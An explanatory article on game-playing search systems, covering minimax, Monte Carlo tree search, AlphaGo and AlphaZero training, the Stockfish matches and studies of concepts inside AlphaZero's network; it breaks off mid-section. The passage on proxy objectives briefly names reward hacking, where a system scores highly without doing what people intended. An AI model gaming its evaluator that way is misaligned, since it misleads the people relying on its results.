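# Search-and-planning systems: from game-playing self-play to general-purpose optimisation

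## What a search-and-planning system is given and what it works out

Search-and-planning systems are computer programs that receive an objective, such as winning a game of chess, and work out how to reach it by trying possible courses of action and comparing the results. The best-known examples play games. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Later systems apply the approach to mathematics and computer programming. In each case, people specify what counts as success and which actions the system may take, and the system works out the strategy.

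### The working parts, in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show every part of such a system. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: which of the nine squares hold a cross or a nought, and whose turn it is. An *action* is a choice open to the player in that state, here any empty square. The *model* is whatever predicts the next state and reward after an action. For a board game, the model is simply the rulebook in the form of code, and its predictions are always right. In other settings a system may have to learn its model from experience. (A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is a different thing: it predicts text.)

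The *objective* is the quantity the system must maximise. In noughts and crosses, it might be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The *evaluator* is the rule or program that calculates the score, here a few lines of code that check for three in a row.

A *policy* gives each available action a probability. A beginner who picks squares at random has a policy, if a poor one; in larger games a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, usually supplies it. A *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods by which programs learn from reward, defines it for a policy π as an average:

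V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward for taking that action in that state, and E is the average over everything that may happen when π picks the actions. In noughts and crosses, every reward before the last move is zero, so the value of a position is the average final score.

*Search* means generating and comparing candidate actions or solutions before choosing one. *Planning* is search over sequences of future actions by means of a model. Take this position, with crosses to move:

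```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
   | X |
---+---+---
   | X | O
```

Middle left looks tempting, since it creates two threats at once, in the left column and in the middle row. It loses, because noughts replies at middle right and completes the right-hand column. A program can find this out with no concept of a threat. It uses the model to play out all six ways in which the game can continue, and the evaluator scores each ending:

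| Crosses plays | Noughts replies | Final score for crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Middle right | Middle left | 0 |
| Middle right | Bottom left | +1 |
| Middle left | Middle right | −1 |
| Middle left | Bottom left | +1 |
| Bottom left | Middle right | −1 |
| Bottom left | Middle left | 0 |

The program then works backwards. On noughts' turns it assumes the reply with the lowest score, and on crosses' turns it takes the move with the highest. Middle right is therefore worth 0 and the other two moves −1, so crosses should play middle right and accept the draw. This procedure is called *minimax*. Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), traces its use in computer chess to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

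The values change if noughts plays differently. Against an opponent who replies at random, middle right is worth +0.5 on average and middle left 0. A value always depends on the policy assumed for later moves, so an estimate based on weak opponents can mislead a player who meets a strong one.

Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, which pass through only 5,478 legal positions. A computer can search all of them and establish that best play by both sides ends in a draw. It does not need to estimate how good a position is, because it can follow every line of play to the end of the game.

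### Why the whole tree is out of reach in Go

If a game offers b legal moves at each turn and lasts d turns, the tree of possible games has roughly b^d branches. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. These values give about 10^123 sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go.

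Faster hardware helps little with numbers this large. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined an average of 200 million positions a second, according to slides on its design from the Hot Chips processor conference. At that speed, a program would take about 20 seconds to look at every sequence of four moves in Go, 80 minutes for five moves, and two weeks for six.

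Chess programs rely on a method called alpha-beta, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. In the position above, the program first finds that middle right secures a draw. When it then finds that noughts has a winning reply to middle left, it can stop examining that move, since no other reply could make it the better one. Plaat shows that in the best case alpha-beta cuts the work to about the square root of the full tree, so it visits a thousand final positions where minimax would visit a million. The program can then search twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Even so, a tree of size 10^360 would be cut only to about 10^180, which is still far too large to search in full.

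A Go program therefore has to leave most of the tree unexamined. It can limit *depth* by stopping after some number of moves and using a value function to estimate the result from there. It can limit *breadth* by considering only moves to which its policy gives a fair probability. The two reductions multiply. Looking ten moves ahead with 250 options at each turn means about 10^24 sequences, but considering only the five most plausible options leaves fewer than ten million. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method at the centre of AlphaGo, makes these cuts unevenly. It grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation and explores the promising branches more.

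Either cut removes the guarantee that the program will find the best move. If the policy gives almost no probability to a strong move, the search may never reach it. If the value function gives a wrong value for the position where the search stops, the error carries back up the tree into the choice of move. The quality of play therefore depends on where the policy and value function come from.

### Experts' rules, human examples, or the score alone

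People designed Deep Blue's value function, which chess programmers call an evaluation function. According to the Hot Chips slides, the aim was to put every evaluation term found in chess books onto the chip, add terms for each known weakness of computer players, and include hooks for external hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes the same design in Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016. Stockfish represented a position as a list of features, such as the material on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, then multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. This worked extremely well in chess, but people had to start again for every other game. In Go, most researchers thought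 that nobody could produce an adequate value function.

Developers can train a system on human games instead of writing the knowledge down. In the first stage of AlphaGo's training, the developers trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions not used in training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. A policy trained this way learns much that experts could not have put into words, but it also learns their mistakes, because the training treats every human move as correct.

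In AlphaGo's second stage, the network therefore learned from games against earlier versions of itself, a form of training known as *self-play*. The developers adjusted it towards moves that had led to wins. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that imitated human moves. Playing without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained only on human moves.

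The policy trained to imitate human players guided AlphaGo's tree search better than the self-play policy did, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues supposed that this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while training for wins concentrates on the single best one.

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that the program, no longer given human games, started from random play and learned only by playing itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied a more general form of the method to three games. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of the 100 games in their match. It examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its learned policy and value function must have directed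 the search far better than Stockfish's handwritten ones.

Four hours understates the computation involved, because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating games during that time. A system that learns from the score alone uses computation in place of human expertise, and it needs a setting where it can play millions of games and get a reliable result from each.

### People choose the end, the system chooses the means

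When researchers say that AlphaZero set its own strategy, they mean only that it learned in training everything a chess teacher would call strategy, such as which openings to play, when to give up a piece and how much a safe king is worth. Its developers supplied the rules, which fix the legal actions and serve as the model. They also chose how to encode the board, how the search should work, how much random variation to add to the moves, and how to score a win (+1), a draw (0) and a loss (−1).

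AlphaZero scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. If the developers had scored a draw at −1, the same algorithm would have favoured risky play in level positions, because a loss would have been no worse than a draw. Training never changes these scores. The program may come to rate a particular pawn structure highly, but only because positions with that structure tended to end in wins.

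This division of labour works if the score captures what people want. The *intended objective* is what they want, and the *proxy objective* is the measurable stand-in that the system maximises. For example, a driver with a carsick child wants an easy journey that does not take too long. A navigation app has no measure of ease, so it minimises predicted minutes. On most days the same route is best by both standards. But if a farm track would save forty seconds, the app scores it as the better route, even though the ride would be harder on the child.

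In Go and chess the gap hardly exists, because the rules define winning and the developers wanted the system to win. It can still appear during training. AlphaGo was first trained to predict human moves, which was a proxy for playing well, and Silver and colleagues described its second stage as a shift towards "the correct goal of winning games". Outside games, people usually have to construct the evaluator themselves, and a system may find an *evaluator exploit* (also called reward hacking or specification gaming), a solution that scores highly without doing what they intended.

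### The line of systems since 2006

For half a century, game programmers held to the principle that a program should try every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Plaat, who worked in that tradition, describes the arrival of MCTS in 2006 as a shock, because it sampled the possibilities, deliberately skipped some moves, and still played Go much better than minimax. A second shock came in 2013, when a neural network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. AlphaGo combined the two ideas. Apart from MCTS and the first reasoning models, every system in the table below comes from DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023.

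| Year | System | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Monte Carlo tree search | Sampling of promising lines replaces the attempt to check every move |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Neural networks supply the policy and value function; training begins with human games |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Self-play from random moves replaces the human games |
| 2019 | MuZero | A learned model replaces the rules during planning |
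| 2022 | AlphaTensor | The search for faster ways to multiply matrices becomes a single-player game |
| 2023 | FunSearch | A language model proposes programs and an evaluator scores them |
| 2024 | AlphaProof | The system searches for mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line |
| 2024 | Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 | Reinforcement learning trains language models to work through a problem at length before answering |
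| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Language models rewrite larger programs over many rounds of scoring |

The systems at the top and bottom of the table are more loosely connected than the layout suggests. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* reports that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote on the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match that the company's latest Gemini language models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. A reasoning model need not contain a tree search, but like AlphaZero, it is trained by producing its own attempts and learning from their scores.

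## How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero uses a single neural network for both its policy and its value function, and trains it on the results of its own searches. AlphaGo Zero introduced this design for Go in 2017. Given a position s, the network returns a probability p for every legal move and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are useless at first. The program uses the network to guide a search, then adjusts the network so that its output without search is closer to the search's result, and repeats this millions of times.

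### One simulation

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the current position, the root of the tree. It runs a fixed number of simulations for each move, 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 in AlphaZero's. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes four numbers that the program stores for every move in the tree. P, the *prior*, is the probability that the network assigned to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the move, W is the sum of the evaluations from those simulations, and Q = W/N is the mean evaluation.

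A simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score (the formula comes below). It does the same from the next position, and the next, until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move and N, W and Q all set to zero.
3. Evaluation. The network processes the new position once. Its move probabilities become the priors of the new entries, and v becomes the estimate of how the game will end. If the game is already over, the actual result replaces v.
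4. Backup. The program retraces its path to the root. For every move on the path it adds 1 to N and adds the evaluation to W, reversing the sign on the opponent's turns, because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

Suppose a move has five visits and a total value of 1.0, so its mean value is 0.20. If a sixth simulation returns −0.40, the total falls to 0.60 and the mean to 0.10.

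Earlier versions of MCTS estimated a position's value with a *rollout*, a fast, rough game played from that position to the end. AlphaGo combined rollouts with a value network, and AlphaGo Zero dropped them. AlphaZero's search also differs from minimax because it averages its estimates, while minimax carries the most extreme one up to the root, even if it is extreme only because of a network error. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets such errors partly cancel, which may be why a neural network and MCTS worked so well together in chess, where older MCTS programs had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

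### The selection rule

The score that decides which move to follow is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the mean value of move a so far, so the search favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior P(s,a) and shrinks as the move's visit count N(s,a) rises. N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, so a move's bonus slowly grows while the search visits other moves. The developers choose the constant c, which sets the weight of exploration relative to value.

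Take a position with three moves after 16 simulations, with c = 1.5. The square root of 16 is 4.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 4/11 ≈ 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

The next simulation goes through C, the move the network gave the lowest probability. C's value of 0.50 comes from a single evaluation and could easily be wrong. If the new simulation returns −0.30, C's mean drops to 0.10 and its score to 0.31, and the search switches to B. If it returns another 0.50, C still has the highest score, at 0.71, and the search keeps visiting it.

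A very low prior can still keep the search from trying a move. With c at 1.5, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 would reach a score of 0.50 only after more than 110,000 simulations. During training, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the priors at the root, giving the network's prior a weight of three quarters and the noise one quarter. This gives every move some chance of being tried, and the search can still reject the bad ones.

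### From search results to training targets

When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The number τ is a *temperature*. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most-visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to vary the games, and a temperature close to zero after that. It sampled each move from π and stored π as the training target for the network's policy.

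Visit counts are a steadier target than mean values. A move can have a high mean after one lucky evaluation, but it gets hundreds of visits only if its value stays high as the search explores it further.

The value target is simpler. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. These labels are crude, since a position gets −1 even if the player to move was well ahead at that point but later lost. But the program drew its training positions from the most recent 500,000 games, and over that many games such errors tend to average out.

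Training then adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to reduce a *loss*, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, this error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. If the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a longer search divided its visits 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, this term is about 1.72. It would fall to its minimum of 0.95 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters (k was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero), which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions.

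### Search as policy improvement

A policy improvement is any step that yields a policy at least as good as the one it started from. Search can provide one because it adds information about positions a few moves later, which the network's first output lacks. Training then brings the network's output closer to the search result. The next search starts with better priors and evaluations, so the same 800 or 1,600 simulations produce a stronger result. Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of *policy iteration*, a method from Ronald Howard's 1960 work that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using the estimates to improve the policy.

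AlphaGo Zero's Elo ratings show how much the network and the search each contribute to its play. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The fully trained program rated 5,185 with search. Its network alone, making a single pass per move and playing whichever move had the highest probability, rated 3,055. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points even after 40 days of training. Yet the network alone was almost level with the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which rated 3,144 with a full search running on 176 graphics processors.

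AlphaZero's designers had put together the selection rule by hand, loosely following earlier work on how to divide trials among options of unknown value. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what it computes. They proved that the search steers the visit shares towards the policy y that maximises

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

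The first part is the average value of the moves if the program picks them according to y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the prior P and is zero when the two are the same. |A| is the number of available moves and N the number of simulations. The formula therefore rewards high value and penalises departure from the network's policy. The penalty weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on what it has found and less on the prior. Researchers who train policies without tree search had arrived at objectives of the same form, called *regularised policy optimisation*.

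In the three-move example, λ is about 0.32, and the ideal policy, which maximises the formula, gives A 39.0%, B 24.5% and C 36.5%. The visit shares are 57.9%, 31.6% and 10.5% (Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for each move to avoid dividing by zero). C is furthest below its ideal share, and the selection rule picks it. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that the ideal policy is the one that makes all the selection scores equal, here at about 0.59.

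The formula also gives a short proof that the ideal policy improves on the prior. The prior itself incurs no penalty, so any policy that scores higher in the formula must have an average value at least as high. In the example, the average rises from 0.17 under the prior to 0.27. The proof assumes the Q values are correct, so the policy can get worse if they are wrong. C's high value comes from a single evaluation, so it could be wrong.

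### When a short search makes the policy worse

AlphaZero trains on the visit shares, which only approximate the ideal policy. If the search in the example stops after its 16 simulations, the shares are 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%. The average value under these shares is 0.156, lower than the 0.17 under the network's own probabilities. Training on this target would cut C's probability from 10% to about 6%, although C has the best value the search found.

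Grill and colleagues give three reasons for such failures. A newly discovered good move needs many more simulations before it shows up in the visit counts. With few simulations, the visit shares can take only a few values. And the search cannot improve the training target for a move it never visits, however good the move is. If the ideal policy stayed fixed during the search, their error bound for any one move's share would be (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of legal moves and N the number of simulations. That is about 4 percentage points for a chess position with 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, 18 points for an empty Go board with 1,600 simulations, and 74 points for a video game with 18 actions and 5 simulations.

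The researchers tested a repair on a scaled-down version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor that plans with a learned model. The repaired version calculated the ideal policy exactly and used it for searching, acting and training. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned faster and finished with clearly higher scores when each search had 5 simulations. From about 24 simulations, the two versions scored about the same, and at 50 the repaired version was only marginally ahead. When the researchers added the changes one at a time, most of the gain at 5 simulations came from the better training target. Their tests covered Atari games and simulated robot control, so they are indirect evidence about chess and Go.

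AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if the search leaves some moves at the root unvisited. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) address this weakness in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, first chooses a small set of moves to examine. For each move, the program draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to log P(a), the logarithm of the prior. It keeps the k moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing k different moves at random according to the policy, and each move is as likely to come first as it is to be picked in a single draw.

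The program then divides its simulations by *sequential halving*, a knockout procedure. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to the design of chemical plants, gives an example with 200 simulations and 16 candidates. Each of the 16 gets 3 simulations, the best 8 get 6 more each, the best 4 get 12 more, and the last 2 get 28 more. At each stage the program ranks the candidates by g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is an increasing function that puts the values on a suitable scale, and it plays the winner of the final stage.

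This ranking explains why the method improves the policy even with a handful of simulations. Without a search, the program would play the move with the highest g + log P. Another move can overtake this default only if a higher Q makes up for its lower g + log P. If the estimated values at the root are accurate, the move played is therefore always at least as good as the default, whatever the random numbers were. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an application to quantum computing, states this condition of the proof explicitly.

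Gumbel AlphaZero also replaces the visit counts as a training target. It uses the value network to estimate the value of each unvisited move, multiplies each move's prior by e^σ(Q), and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the simplest scaling, σ(Q) = Q, the probabilities in the example become 55.5% for A, 30.7% for B and 13.8% for C. C's probability now rises, and the average value is 0.19 rather than 0.156. *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) restates the proof for this kind of update and extends it from single moves to whole sequences of choices.

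*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* reports that the new algorithms matched the best existing results on Go, chess and Atari, and did significantly better than earlier methods with few simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that such a provable improvement is unusual among variants of MCTS, most of which are rules of thumb. Longer searches still help. *MiniZero* (2023) proposes using only 2 simulations a move early in training and gradually raising the number to 200, within the same total budget.

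### Training runs and results in Go

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, with each move taking about 0.4 seconds. At 150 moves a game, playing them one after another on one machine would have taken about nine years. After 36 hours, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, it beat that version 100–0, using a single machine with four of Google's specialised processors (TPUs), while its opponent used 48.

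Part of that margin came from a better network. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Using a *residual* network, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. These changes would have helped a program trained on human games too.

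In a second, more direct test of the training method, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It started out stronger than the self-play program and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3% right against 49.0%. But the self-play program beat it within 24 hours of training, so the network's greater accuracy at imitating experts did not make it the stronger player.

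The researchers then trained a larger network, without human examples, over 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network architecture, but it began with human games and used handcrafted features of the board.

AlphaZero removed some parts of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected the board to get eight times as much training data. AlphaZero did not, because this does not work in chess, where pawns move in one direction. It also estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess games can be drawn. In the 2017 runs it played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. For the fuller evaluation published in 2018, the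 Go training took 13 days.

### The two matches against Stockfish

In their first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Silver and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the settings to match computer chess tournaments, but the conditions were open to several objections. Each program had exactly one minute for every move. In tournaments, programs can spend longer on critical positions, so the fixed minute made Stockfish's time management useless. Stockfish also had only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions to avoid analysing them again. It examined 70 million positions a second, or about 4.2 billion a minute, far more than a gigabyte can hold. The version of Stockfish dated from the previous year, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, with no agreed way to compare the hardware.

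The 2018 evaluation answered most of these objections. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong *opening book* (a store of prepared first moves), and it won when games started from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship.

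With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second. The original conditions may explain some of the difference, although more thinking time also tends to produce more draws. The effect of hardware is hard to isolate because Stockfish cannot use the processors AlphaZero was designed for. The best evidence is a test that AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. DeepMind ran all of these matches itself.

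In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 world champion program. In Go, it won 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, even though AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board. Silver and colleagues found that independent training runs reached similar strength, so the results did not depend on one lucky run.

### Why an equal opponent makes a good teacher

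A program that learns from wins and losses needs both. An untrained network playing Stockfish would lose every game, so every position would get the label −1, and the network couldn't learn from the labels which moves were better. An opponent that always lost would cause the same problem, because every label would be +1. If p is the chance of winning, the result of a game carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. This is 1 bit for an evenly matched game and 0.08 bits for a game that one side wins 99% of the time.

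In self-play, both sides use the same network, so the system always has an evenly matched opponent. AlphaGo Zero played games in batches of 25,000, using the best network so far for both sides. A candidate network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it, which an equally strong candidate would do by luck about one time in fifty. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network, and it still learned well.

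The difficulty rises with the program's skill. When both sides play at random, the side that happens to capture more stones wins more often, so the program learns early that capturing is valuable. Once both sides can capture and defend, simple captures no longer decide the game, and the results depend on subtler differences. Self-play cannot reveal a weakness that both sides share and neither exploits, which limits what it can guarantee.

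The games that Silver and colleagues published from the three-day run fit this account. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, concentrating greedily on capturing stones. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. The game from hour 70 had several battles at once, and White won by half a point.

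## Strategies that no one taught the system

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, searched professional Go games from 1950 to 2021 for the first move that made each game differ from all earlier ones. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of games were new. A program that plays at random also produces unprecedented games, so a strategy counts as novel here only if it lies outside what experts do and also works.

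Researchers have looked for such strategies in sequences of moves, in standard openings and inside the neural network. They mostly use the programs to test whether the strategies work, because no human player can judge this better.

### Move 37

The best-known example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals mostly play on the third and fourth. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

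The policy network that guided AlphaGo's search had learned to predict human moves, and it gave move 37 a very low probability. Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37* repeats the usual figure of about one in ten thousand. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo appeared before the match and can't be used to check this figure, so it is best treated as approximate.

The search could still choose the move because a high average value can outweigh a low prior. The move's value must therefore have been very high, as the blogger katbailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*. That value came partly from fast simulated games and partly from the value network, which, according to Silver and colleagues, had learned from the results of AlphaGo's own games in the version that played Lee. Human precedent influenced how soon the search tried the move, but the value network could rate it highly even if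 no professional would have played it.

A low prior delays a move for longer when the alternatives look better. If the selection rule's constant is 1.5, as in the earlier examples, and the other moves score 0.50, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 11 million simulations. If the other moves score 0.05, as in a close game, it first tries the move after about 111,000. AlphaGo used different settings, but an unlikely move has a much better chance of being tried in an even position.

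### Openings rediscovered and dropped

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, so it had to rediscover any human strategy it used. *Joseki* are corner sequences that Go players regard as fair to both sides. Silver and colleagues recorded when five common joseki first appeared in the program's training games, and which corner sequence it played most often at each stage of training.

After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent choice was a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3–3 invasion, in which a player enters the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals also play this joseki, or standard corner sequence. AlphaGo Zero later more often chose a new variation that professionals had not known.

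Centuries of human play and three days of self-play arrived at these same joseki, which suggests that the sequences reflect something about Go itself. The switch to a new variation is weaker evidence against the old one because it shows what worked against a copy of the program, although a player that strong is a good guide.

AlphaGo Zero did not learn Go in the order that people do. A *ladder* is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it zigzags across the board. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training. A likely reason is that a ladder's outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. AlphaGo Zero had no teacher to explain this and had to work it out from the results of games.

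### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In chess, researchers have looked for the same overlap inside the network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took positions from 100,000 human games and used code to label them with chess concepts. Some labels came from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. A label could be yes or no, such as whether a player still had both bishops, or a number, such as how freely the pieces could move.

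They then tested whether a simple formula, called a *probe*, could recover each label from the network's activations, the numbers that a layer produces when it processes a position. For a numerical concept the probe is

g(z) = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. The researchers fitted w and b on up to 100,000 positions, left the network unchanged, and tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If a formula this simple works, the layer holds the information in a form that is easy to use.

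McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and at many points in a one-million-step training run. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. They also improved from layer to layer, usually levelling off about halfway through the network's 20 main blocks. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network did much worse, so the concepts had emerged in training. McGrath and colleagues report in the study's 2021 preprint that a second run developed in much the same way. They also found that the network's value estimates at first depended mainly on material, while king safety and piece mobility became important only relatively late.

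AlphaZero's progress differed from the history of human chess. It began with different openings and played a wider variety of moves. Its network also moved away from some of Stockfish's concepts as it got stronger. For example, Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to recover from the network's activations, then harder.

Some of the largest errors came in 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score predicted a value far more favourable to White than Stockfish's own. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. The activations may already have reflected the coming capture, which Stockfish's score for the current position did not.

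A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose a move. The study could find only concepts that people had already defined. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either select moves or compute features that were not on their list.

### Ideas missing from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for concepts without starting from a human-made list. They first compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rated lower. They ignored pairs with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between the two lines might have been arbitrary.

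They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the weights by the activations and adding up the results measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. For a plan that builds something up, such as more active pieces, this measure must be higher along the preferred line:

v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) those for the inferior one. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that satisfy these conditions, the method looks for one with the smallest total weight. This sets most weights to zero and helps isolate a single idea.

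Many such lists would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers kept a concept only if it passed two tests. Examples of it had to help another AI system improve on similar positions, and it had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from those of grandmasters. To see where such information might be, they passed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the human games did. The raw board positions showed the opposite pattern, so the difference is not explained by AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

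In one example, White is attacking a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues describe it as the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and were better at finding its moves afterwards. Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept. A study of four players can show that such teaching is possible but gives little idea of how well it usually works. The test measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it did not establish whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

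The evidence that the ideas were new is also indirect. The comparison used human games, as AlphaZero's network represented them, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that went against traditional principles. This may be why the grandmasters could learn them from examples.

### How professional Go changed

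Professional Go offers a much larger test of whether people can learn from these programs. Shin and colleagues examined the first 60 moves of each game in their database, a total of 5.8 million moves. For each move, the Go program KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and compared the human choice with its own. The move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in winning chances, in percentage points. If KataGo's move wins 52% of the time and the professional's move 49%, the professional's move scores 97.

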